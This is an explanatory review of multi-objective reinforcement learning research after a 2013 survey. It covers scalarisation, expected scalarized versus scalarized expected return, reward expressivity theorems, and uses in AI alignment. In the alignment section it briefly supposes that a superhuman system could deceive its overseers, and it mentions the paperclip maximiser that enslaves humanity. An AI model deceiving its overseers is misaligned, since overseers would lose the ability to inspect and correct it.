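Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared Pareto Q-learning with repeated single-policy learning. Their main test was a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a standard benchmark in which a submarine looks for treasure. Treasures farther away are worth more, but each step carries a one-point penalty. The Pareto front has ten solutions and is concave, so the middle solutions lie below the straight line between the two extremes. Shah and Jeewa ran ordinary Q-learning with 11 weight settings, for 400,000 steps each, first with weighted sums and then with the Tchebycheff function, and averaged the results over ten trials. One of their measures was hypervolume, the size of the region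 that the solutions dominate, measured from a fixed reference point.

| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume, out of 801.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with weighted sums | 2 | 777.66 |
| Q-learning with the Tchebycheff function | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |

Pareto Q-learning also settled after about 60,000 steps, compared with 150,000 for the other two. Shah and Jeewa conclude that researchers should move towards algorithms that learn all solutions in one run.

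Whether the missing solutions matter depends on the user. Weighted sums found only the two extremes, (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64), as theory predicts for a concave front. A user who cares about averages and accepts choosing between them at random needs only these two. Choosing the distant treasure with probability 0.722 gives an average of about (13.71, −6.52), which is better than the solution (13.71, −8.33) on the front. The poor result for the Tchebycheff function is more informative, because every solution on the front is best under that function for some weights. The 11 settings may have missed those weights, and Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which does not hold for this function.

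Shah and Jeewa's second test was Four-Room, which has three objectives and an unknown front. It had too many combinations of states and actions for Pareto Q-learning, so the evidence for that method comes from only one small problem. They compared the other two methods with 64 weight settings. This time weighted sums did better, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49. Weighted sums also found more solutions, 12 against 9 in the results table, though the text gives 14 and 11.

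Later methods use neural networks to handle larger problems. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), by Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, trains one network to cover the whole front. It treats the front as made up of deterministic stationary policies, although White's example shows that non-stationary policies can dominate these. Roijers also co-supervised Röpke's doctoral thesis, *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (2026). It breaks the search for a front into a series of single-objective problems, much as Optimistic Linear Support does for a CCS, and also covers deterministic policies with memory.

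### One policy for every weight

An agent can also learn a single function that takes the weights as an input. The survey already included an example by Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli, who worked on reservoirs. They started from fitted Q-iteration, which takes a batch of recorded experience, estimates the return that follows each action, fits a function to these estimates, and uses the function to improve the estimates. They copied each recorded step many times, gave each copy randomly chosen weights, and fitted one function to the enlarged data. The function could then interpolate to weights that were not in the data.

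Kubo and colleagues' method from 2026 does this with two neural networks. One takes a state, an action and the user's weights and estimates the value of each objective, and the other takes a state and the weights and chooses an action. With weighted sums, a tiny change in weights can abruptly change the best policy, as from C to A at a weight of 2/3, so Kubo and colleagues use a smoothed Tchebycheff function instead. They prove that each weight vector then has exactly one best value vector, which changes gradually with the weights as long as no weight gets too close to zero. The proof covers problems small enough to solve with tables, not the neural networks.

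In tests on eight tasks with discrete actions, Kubo and colleagues' method had an average rank of 1.75 among six methods on hypervolume, while weighted sums ranked 4.25. On expected utility, which is closer to the goal of the survey's approach, their method ranked 3.12 and the runner-up 3.38, a difference smaller than the margins of error, which were more than 0.5. Kubo and colleagues also tested model-based versions on robot control tasks, with 500,000 steps of real experience instead of two million. They ranked these separately from the model-free methods, so the results do not show whether models save as much data as Roijers and colleagues had hoped.

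Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, doubt that one policy should serve everyone, because experience gathered for one set of weights may be of little use for another if objectives conflict strongly. Their algorithm trains a small set of policies and sends each new case to the policy with the highest expected return for the user's weights. They report an 8% average improvement in hypervolume on a standard set of tasks. For weighted sums, they prove that picking the best policy from a fixed set is as good as any mixture of the policies in it. The algorithm returns to the survey's idea of a coverage set but limits the set's size.

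### When every run counts

Roijers and colleagues knew of no paper on multi-objective Markov decision processes that used expected scalarized return (ESR), the average utility of individual runs, instead of scalarized expected return (SER), the utility of the average return. They called this gap "a critical direction for future research." ESR is the right criterion for a patient who undergoes a treatment only once.

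Their example has four states. From the first, action a₁ leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of (3, 0) at every step or one that gives (0, 3), while a₂ always leads to a state that gives (1, 1). The user's utility is the product of the two returns. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step from the second onwards is worth 9.

| Action | Return in a single run | Utility of the average (SER) | Average utility (ESR) |
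|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (27, 0) or (0, 27) | 13.5 × 13.5 = 182.25 | 0 |
| a₂ | (9, 9) | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |

Under SER the user prefers a₁, and under ESR a₂.

This also limits the survey's main result, that a CCS is enough whenever the user accepts random choice. In White's example, an even mixture of always taking a₁ and always taking a₂ has a utility of 15 × 15 = 225 under SER. But each run earns nothing on one objective, so any mixture of the two scores 0 under ESR. Always taking a₃ scores 100 and alternating between a₁ and a₂ scores about 224, but neither policy is in the CCS.

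Random choice has no advantage under ESR. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) study problems with a single decision and note that ESR always has a deterministic optimal policy, just as a single-objective problem does. They also point out that SER is hard to optimise from samples. In the four-state example, every run with a₁ has a utility of 0, so averaging the utilities of any number of these runs never gives the SER of 182.25.

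Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé published a learning algorithm for ESR in 2018, called Expected Utility Policy Gradient. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it adjusts a policy π to minimise

−Σ u(R⁻ₜ + R⁺ₜ) · log π(a | s, R⁻ₜ, t)

Here u is the utility function, R⁻ₜ is the reward vector collected before step t, and R⁺ₜ is the reward vector collected from step t on. The algorithm applies u only to the total reward for the whole run, and makes the actions taken in runs with high utility more likely. The policy can depend on the time and the rewards so far.

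Hayes and colleagues used the same total in two planning algorithms. Each algorithm simulates many possible futures from the current state, adds the rewards already collected to the simulated future rewards, and applies the utility function to the sum. Hayes and colleagues report that both outperformed the best existing methods for ESR.

These algorithms work only if the utility function is known. If it is unknown, planning requires a new kind of solution set, because two policies with the same average return can have very different ESR. In 2023, Röpke and others proposed the distributional undominated set, which is based on comparing the full probability distributions of policies' returns. In theory, it contains every policy that is optimal under SER or ESR. Röpke's thesis adds a smaller set for users who maximise expected utility.

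### Rewards after deployment

Under ESR an agent often needs an augmented state, which combines the state of the environment with the rewards gathered so far. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out that such an agent, unlike an ordinary one, must keep receiving rewards after it has finished learning, because it needs them to keep track of part of its state. Earlier work had overlooked this practical requirement.

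In their first example, the agent receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and then chooses either (4, 0) or (0, 4). Its utility is the smaller of its total rewards on the two objectives. If it observes the first reward, it can always choose the other one and finish with (4, 4), a utility of 4. If it doesn't, half the time it picks the same reward again and gets a utility of 0, so its average utility is 2.

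This matters little in a video game, where the program that computes the rewards is always available. But engineers who train robots to fold clothes or handle fluids may measure success with thermal cameras and motion sensors that the customer won't have. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions after deployment.

But the model can predict only the average. For the first step it predicts (2, 2), so the agent cannot tell what actually happened. Vamplew and Foale's second example adds a safe route that always ends with (3, 3). An agent trained on true rewards ignores this route because it expects a utility of 4 from the gamble. Once it has to rely on predictions, it gets only 2. An agent trained on predictions from the start takes the safe route and gets 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training on predicted rewards whenever the true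 rewards will be unavailable later.

### Several timescales at once

Choosing between SER and ESR assumes that utility depends either on long-run averages or on single runs. In *It's a matter of timescale* (2026), Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, including Roijers and Vamplew, argue that both can matter in the same problem, as can individual steps. For example, a toxic substance can harm a worker through one large dose, the total over a month, or years of low exposure.

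They simulated a company that assigns three workers to three tasks every day for 30 days. A worker's daily dose is the toxicity of the task (70, 25 or 10) times one minus the worker's skill (0.75, 0.6 or 0.2), plus random noise. Utility falls along an S-shaped curve centred on a dose of 25 per day or 400 per month. If the most skilled worker always does the most toxic task, their average daily dose is 17.5, which is below the daily threshold but adds up to 525 over the month, above the monthly threshold. A planner who looks only at single days would miss this.

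Mertens and colleagues trained a different algorithm for each criterion, and a fourth for all three combined:

| What the algorithm optimised | Schedule it learned |
|---|---|
| Utility of each day | Keeps workers on the tasks that match their skill |
| Utility of each month (ESR) | Rotates workers, so that all three receive about 400 a month but sometimes exceed the daily threshold |
| Utility of the long-run monthly average (SER) | Rotates the two more skilled workers and sacrifices the least skilled |
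| All three combined | Gives the least skilled worker the most toxic task even more often |

They take the last result as a sign that the company needs more staff or better protection, a need that a planner using ESR alone might miss.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the argument. Mertens and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and they ran each algorithm with only three random seeds. The difference between the ESR and SER schedules may also come from the algorithms rather than the criteria. With the paper's utility function, a worker at 400 a month contributes 0.5, so the ESR schedule scores about 1.5 out of 3. Always giving the most toxic task to the least skilled worker would score close to 2, because the other two would stay far below the threshold, and this holds for single months as well as for averages. The ESR algorithm therefore seems to have missed the best schedule by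 its own criterion. Sacrificing one worker can score well because the workers' utilities are added up, so the safety of two can make up for harm to the third.

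## How the survey's ideas were revised, disputed and used after 2013

Roijers, Vamplew, Whiteson and Dazeley soon took their case to researchers in reinforcement learning, where they thought multi-objective methods were underrepresented. *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, a workshop paper by Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), repeated the survey's three scenarios and its argument for deriving the solution set from the user's utility. They agreed that the utility a user gets from a policy is a single number, but argued that sometimes nobody can state the problem with a single objective when the agent has to learn.

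*Multi-Objective Planning under Uncertainty* (Whiteson and Roijers, 2016) turned the survey into an afternoon tutorial with 114 slides for the planning conference ICAPS. The book *Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Roijers and Whiteson, 2017) kept the survey's taxonomy and added a distinction between two ways of building algorithms. An inner loop method changes a single-objective algorithm internally so that it handles sets of vectors, as convex hull value iteration does. An outer loop method repeatedly calls an unchanged single-objective algorithm, as Optimistic Linear Support does.

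### A guide for practitioners

The *Practical Guide*, which 18 researchers released in 2021 and published in a journal the following year, revised the survey most thoroughly. All of the survey's authors except Whiteson took part. The guide opens with the way engineers usually handle several objectives. For a reservoir, an engineer might set a large penalty for floods, a reward for power and a penalty for missed irrigation, train an agent, look at its behaviour, and change the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. The guide raises five objections to this:

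1. The engineer tries only a few reward functions, so the result may be far from the best available.
2. The engineer makes trade-offs that belong to somebody else, such as a government, and has to guess their effects. Doubling the reward for power need not double the power.
3. The agent's choices are hard to explain. If a household robot breaks a vase, a single value function shows only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower. Separate values could show that swerving would have raised the risk of hitting the dog by 0.5%, and the owner could then judge whether the estimate or the trade-off was wrong.
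4. Additive scalar rewards cannot express every preference.
5. People change their minds, and the agent then needs retraining.

These objections call for different remedies. Addressing the third requires separate value estimates, which an agent with fixed weights can also keep, but not a set of policies. The fourth applies only to nonlinear utility. As evidence, the guide compares two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. In 2012, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues got acceptable results with a scalar reward. A year later, Brys and colleagues tried several utility functions with various settings, and some of the resulting policies were better. This supports the first objection, although a more systematic search over scalar rewards might have found the same policies.

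In place of trial and error, the guide recommends five steps:

1. Collect everything already known about the user's utility, including whether it depends on averages or on single runs.
2. Decide which policies to allow, for example whether they may choose at random.
3. Derive the solution set from the first two steps.
4. Choose or design an algorithm that computes this set.
5. If the set contains several policies, design a way for the user to pick one.

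The third step relies on the survey's taxonomy. The guide adds new scenarios to the column headings but leaves the solution in every box unchanged. The first step now includes a question about single runs, but the taxonomy covers only averages, so it offers no solution to an engineer planning a treatment that a patient will undergo once. The guide acknowledges that nobody had yet defined a coverage set for expected scalarized return (ESR).

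The guide replaces the survey's unknown weights with an unknown utility function. The function itself can therefore vary, whereas the survey's definitions fix the function f and let only its parameters w vary. The guide's approach suits a planner who doesn't know whether a user cares about a weighted sum of the objectives or about the worst one.

The guide also adds three scenarios. In the *interactive decision support scenario*, the agent learns about the user and the environment at the same time and ends up with one policy. For example, a traveller who cannot put a number on comfort might rank a few proposed journeys while the agent is still learning. In the *dynamic utility function scenario*, preferences change over time. A submarine can take more than ten years to build, so plans for buying military equipment have to remain useful after a change of government. If planners have computed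 a set of policies in advance, a new government can switch to another policy from the set without a period of poor performance.

In the *review and adjust scenario*, people inspect the chosen policy and may then change the problem. A city might treat pollution as one objective, see on a map that its traffic plan pollutes the area around a school, and split pollution into two objectives. The scenario goes further than the survey, whose coverage sets guarantee a best policy only for the objectives already listed.

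### The dispute over scalar rewards

In *Reward is enough*, Sutton and three colleagues (Silver, Singh et al., 2021) made a new claim for scalar rewards. They proposed that intelligence, including abilities such as perception and language, can be explained as a means of maximising reward. A squirrel that only wants to reduce its hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, and memory to find the ones it has buried. Silver and colleagues expect artificial agents to develop such abilities in the same way, and think the choice of reward may matter little. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing.

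They distinguish their hypothesis from Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which says that rewards can represent all goals. Theirs concerns the abilities that emerge when an agent pursues any one such goal. They discuss multiple objectives only briefly. They write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as risk-averse utilities, and they treat multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions do not usually generalise.

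Twelve researchers, including Roijers and Dazeley, replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021). They accept that a scalar reward could produce knowledge, imitation and basic language, but argue that vectors are the general case, since a scalar is a vector with one entry. An agent that learns about each objective separately can also adapt almost immediately when its goals change, whereas an agent that has seen only one combined number lacks the information to do so.

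The second point is stronger. The first relies on a different sense of "general" from that of Silver and colleagues, who mean an agent that can cope with any environment. A method for vector rewards also needs a utility function before it can choose a single policy.

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that although evolution selects for reproduction, animals have separate drives for food, water and company, and the brain values food more when the animal is hungry. They conclude that these drives are not traded off at a fixed rate. This does not rule out a scalar reward. Silver and colleagues count the body as part of the agent's environment, so a single reward could depend on how hungry the animal is.

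Vamplew and colleagues' last argument is about safety. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. But a vector of rewards that leaves out human welfare would be dangerous too. Their stronger point is that people can inspect and correct separate objectives more easily than a single total. They concede that even this might not control a superhuman system, which could deceive its overseers.

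### What a scalar reward can express

Mathematics can settle part of the dispute. Several papers have worked out which preferences a scalar *Markov* reward can express, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider a known rule that ranks policies by their values on k objectives. They ask whether a scalar Markov reward can produce the same ranking of all policies, with the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor. They prove that if any such reward exists, then some weighted sum of the original rewards also works:

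R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

If no weighted sum of the objectives ranks policies correctly, no scalar Markov reward does either. Such a reward therefore can't represent the preferences of users who judge a policy by its lowest-valued objective, count how many thresholds it meets, or put their objectives in a strict order of priority. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a problem where the same objective always has the lowest value.

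The metro timetables show why the result depends on ranking all policies. Suppose the operator considers energy only to break ties in punctuality. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A scores 8, D 7, C 6.8, E 5.8 and B 2, which matches the operator's order. But choosing A with probability 0.3 and C otherwise gives an average of (7.9, 4.2), which scores 7.16. The weighted sum therefore ranks this mixture above D = (8, 3), although D is more punctual. Other weights produce similar mistakes. The weighted sum would be enough for an operator who only needed the best timetable, because A comes first either way.

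Skalse and Abate compare all policies because learning algorithms often miss the optimum, so a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly. If only the best policy matters, the question of whether a suitable reward exists is almost trivial. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out that a reward of +1 for each action a deterministic stationary policy would take, and −1 for every other action, makes that policy optimal, but the engineer would have to know the policy already.

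Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, starts from a list of acceptable and unacceptable policies instead of a ranking. One example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. Any single reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. Two rewards, each with a minimum total, can separate them. For example, the second action can earn (1, −1) and the first (0, 0), with required totals of at least 2 and −8. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the first action gives (0, 0), which fails the first threshold, and always taking the second gives (10, −10), which fails the second. The acceptable policies have totals between these and meet both thresholds.

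Miura proves that vector rewards with thresholds can separate any list of acceptable deterministic policies from any list of unacceptable ones, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy visit the same states and take the same actions equally often. The proof concerns problems with constraints, which the survey had left out.

None of this rules out a reward that depends on the past. The first four of Bowling and colleagues' five axioms are the usual axioms of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. If preferences over histories satisfy these four, an engineer can use the change in utility at each step as the reward, although computing it may require the whole history. A Markov reward also requires the fifth axiom, which states that adding the same step to the start of two histories scales the difference in their worth by a fixed factor.

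These axioms divide the survey's known weights scenario into two cases. A user who cares about the average utility of single runs (ESR) satisfies the first four axioms, so the conversion works if the engineer adds past rewards to the state. This adds many extra states, a problem the survey describes.

Converting a multi-objective problem to one with a scalar reward can fail for a user who cares about the utility of the average (SER). In White's example, if utility is the product of the two objectives, (30, 0) and (0, 30) are both worth 0, but an even mixture of them is worth 225. No scalar reward can reproduce this preference, even one that depends on the whole history, because if two outcomes have the same expected sum of rewards, an even mixture of them has that sum too. The survey defined value as an average, so the conversion it called undesirable is impossible for such a user.

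Silver and colleagues' claim about risk depends on the same distinction. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can turn a risk-neutral goal into a risk-averse one across all possible histories. But Silver and colleagues let rewards depend on the past, so their claim holds for ESR.

Even a weighted sum can cause problems if objectives have different discount factors, which the survey's model does not allow. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and the agent adds up the two values.

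| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up following the worst plan. Pitis proves that no method of combining objectives with arbitrary discount factors can at once satisfy the expected utility axioms, keep plans consistent over time, and treat two options as equally good whenever they are equally good on every objective. Letting rewards depend on the past solves the problem but requires one extra parameter per objective.

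All of these theorems assume that somebody has already specified the preferences, so they don't affect the survey's other two scenarios, in which the weights aren't known until after planning or learning, or nobody can state them.

By 2024 some researchers who worked mainly with single rewards had also become more cautious about the reward hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it as one of the dogmas and recommends being open to other ways of describing an agent's goals. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues extended the utility-based approach to single-reward problems, where they think it could help with risk, safety and uncertain objectives.

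### Uses in AI alignment

The survey's ideas also entered AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) examined ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks for constraining AI. These frameworks all require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict, and the paper shows how to represent them as utility functions. Like the survey, it starts from what people want and works out what kind of function expresses it. But having several factors does not by itself make a scalar reward inadequate, because an ordinary single-objective algorithm would be enough if people agreed on fixed weights for adding the factors together.

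The reply to Silver and colleagues adds that designers are unlikely to choose the right rewards at the first attempt, because moral values differ between cultures and political parties, and philosophers disagree about ethics too. Designing AI for people with different values is often called pluralistic alignment, and Vamplew and colleagues propose the review and adjust cycle as a way to do it. An agent computes a set of policies, someone selects one, and an overseer later reviews the results and can change the utility function or the objectives. If a parrot flew into an automated factory whose controller had never weighed animal safety against production, the controller could hand the decision to a person or shut down safely. If it had no time for either, people would review its choice afterwards. Of the alignment proposals discussed here, this one makes the fullest use of the survey's approach,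 which separates planning, selection and execution.

The *Practical Guide* warns against solving such problems by treating each objective as an agent and having the agents vote or bargain. The result may not maximise anyone's utility, and a bargaining equilibrium can be worse than another option on every objective. An altruistic agent can, however, treat other people's utilities as its own objectives.

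Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley also argued against scalar rewards on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. Another forum post, *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, cites their earlier argument and discusses ways to combine an action's values, such as requiring a minimum on one objective. It borrows the idea of a value vector, but starts with possible functions for combining the values instead of deriving them from a user's preferences.

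Some recent work on language models combines rewards without needing the survey's methods. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes how to train models that search for information before answering. The reward is a score for the answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding information, both between 0 and 1. A perfect answer therefore always gets a higher reward than a worthless one, but an answer scoring 0.6 with full progress (0.85 in total) gets a higher reward than one scoring 0.8 with none. The researchers tried several coefficients on 3,840 saved runs to see how often such reversals occurred.

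Here engineers choose the weight themselves, a practice the *Practical Guide* criticizes. But progress in searching is mainly a means to better answers, and rewarding it gives the model something to learn from when all its attempts at a question get the same score. The utility-based approach adds little because the weight is known and the combination is linear.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) builds on another method used with language models, in which people compare two examples of behaviour and an algorithm infers a scalar reward from their choices. The method usually assumes that people can always either prefer one example or call the two equally good. Drago and colleagues also let them answer "incomparable", for instance when one car journey is faster and the other safer. They note that researchers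 commonly discard such cases, although these show where objectives conflict.

To infer several rewards, they give each possible answer a score based on δ, the vector of differences in utility between the two options:

- First is better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- Second is better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- Equally good: α
- Incomparable: c√d · std(δ) + β

Here d is the number of objectives, std is the standard deviation, and α, β and c describe the person's habits. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. With two objectives and α = 1, β = 0 and c = 1, a difference of (4, 4) gives a 94% chance of "first is better", and a difference of (4, −4) gives a 98% chance of "incomparable".

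The extra answer makes learning harder. When two options are incomparable, swapping them should not change the answer. Drago and colleagues prove that this symmetry makes the fitting problem non-convex for any model that gives sensible answers in extreme cases, so an algorithm may get stuck at a poor solution. Their bound on the error includes a term that does not vanish.

Like Luo and Pappas, Drago and colleagues take the Pareto front as the goal and cite the survey for it, although Roijers and colleagues argue there against assuming this. But they have a reason for wanting the whole front that was not considered in the survey. Roijers and colleagues assume that whoever picks a policy reduces its values to a single utility, if only in their head, so any two options are comparable. Drago and colleagues think that a person can rationally decline to rank two options. For such a person, an algorithm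 has no grounds for discarding anything on the front, but someone still has to choose which policy to execute.
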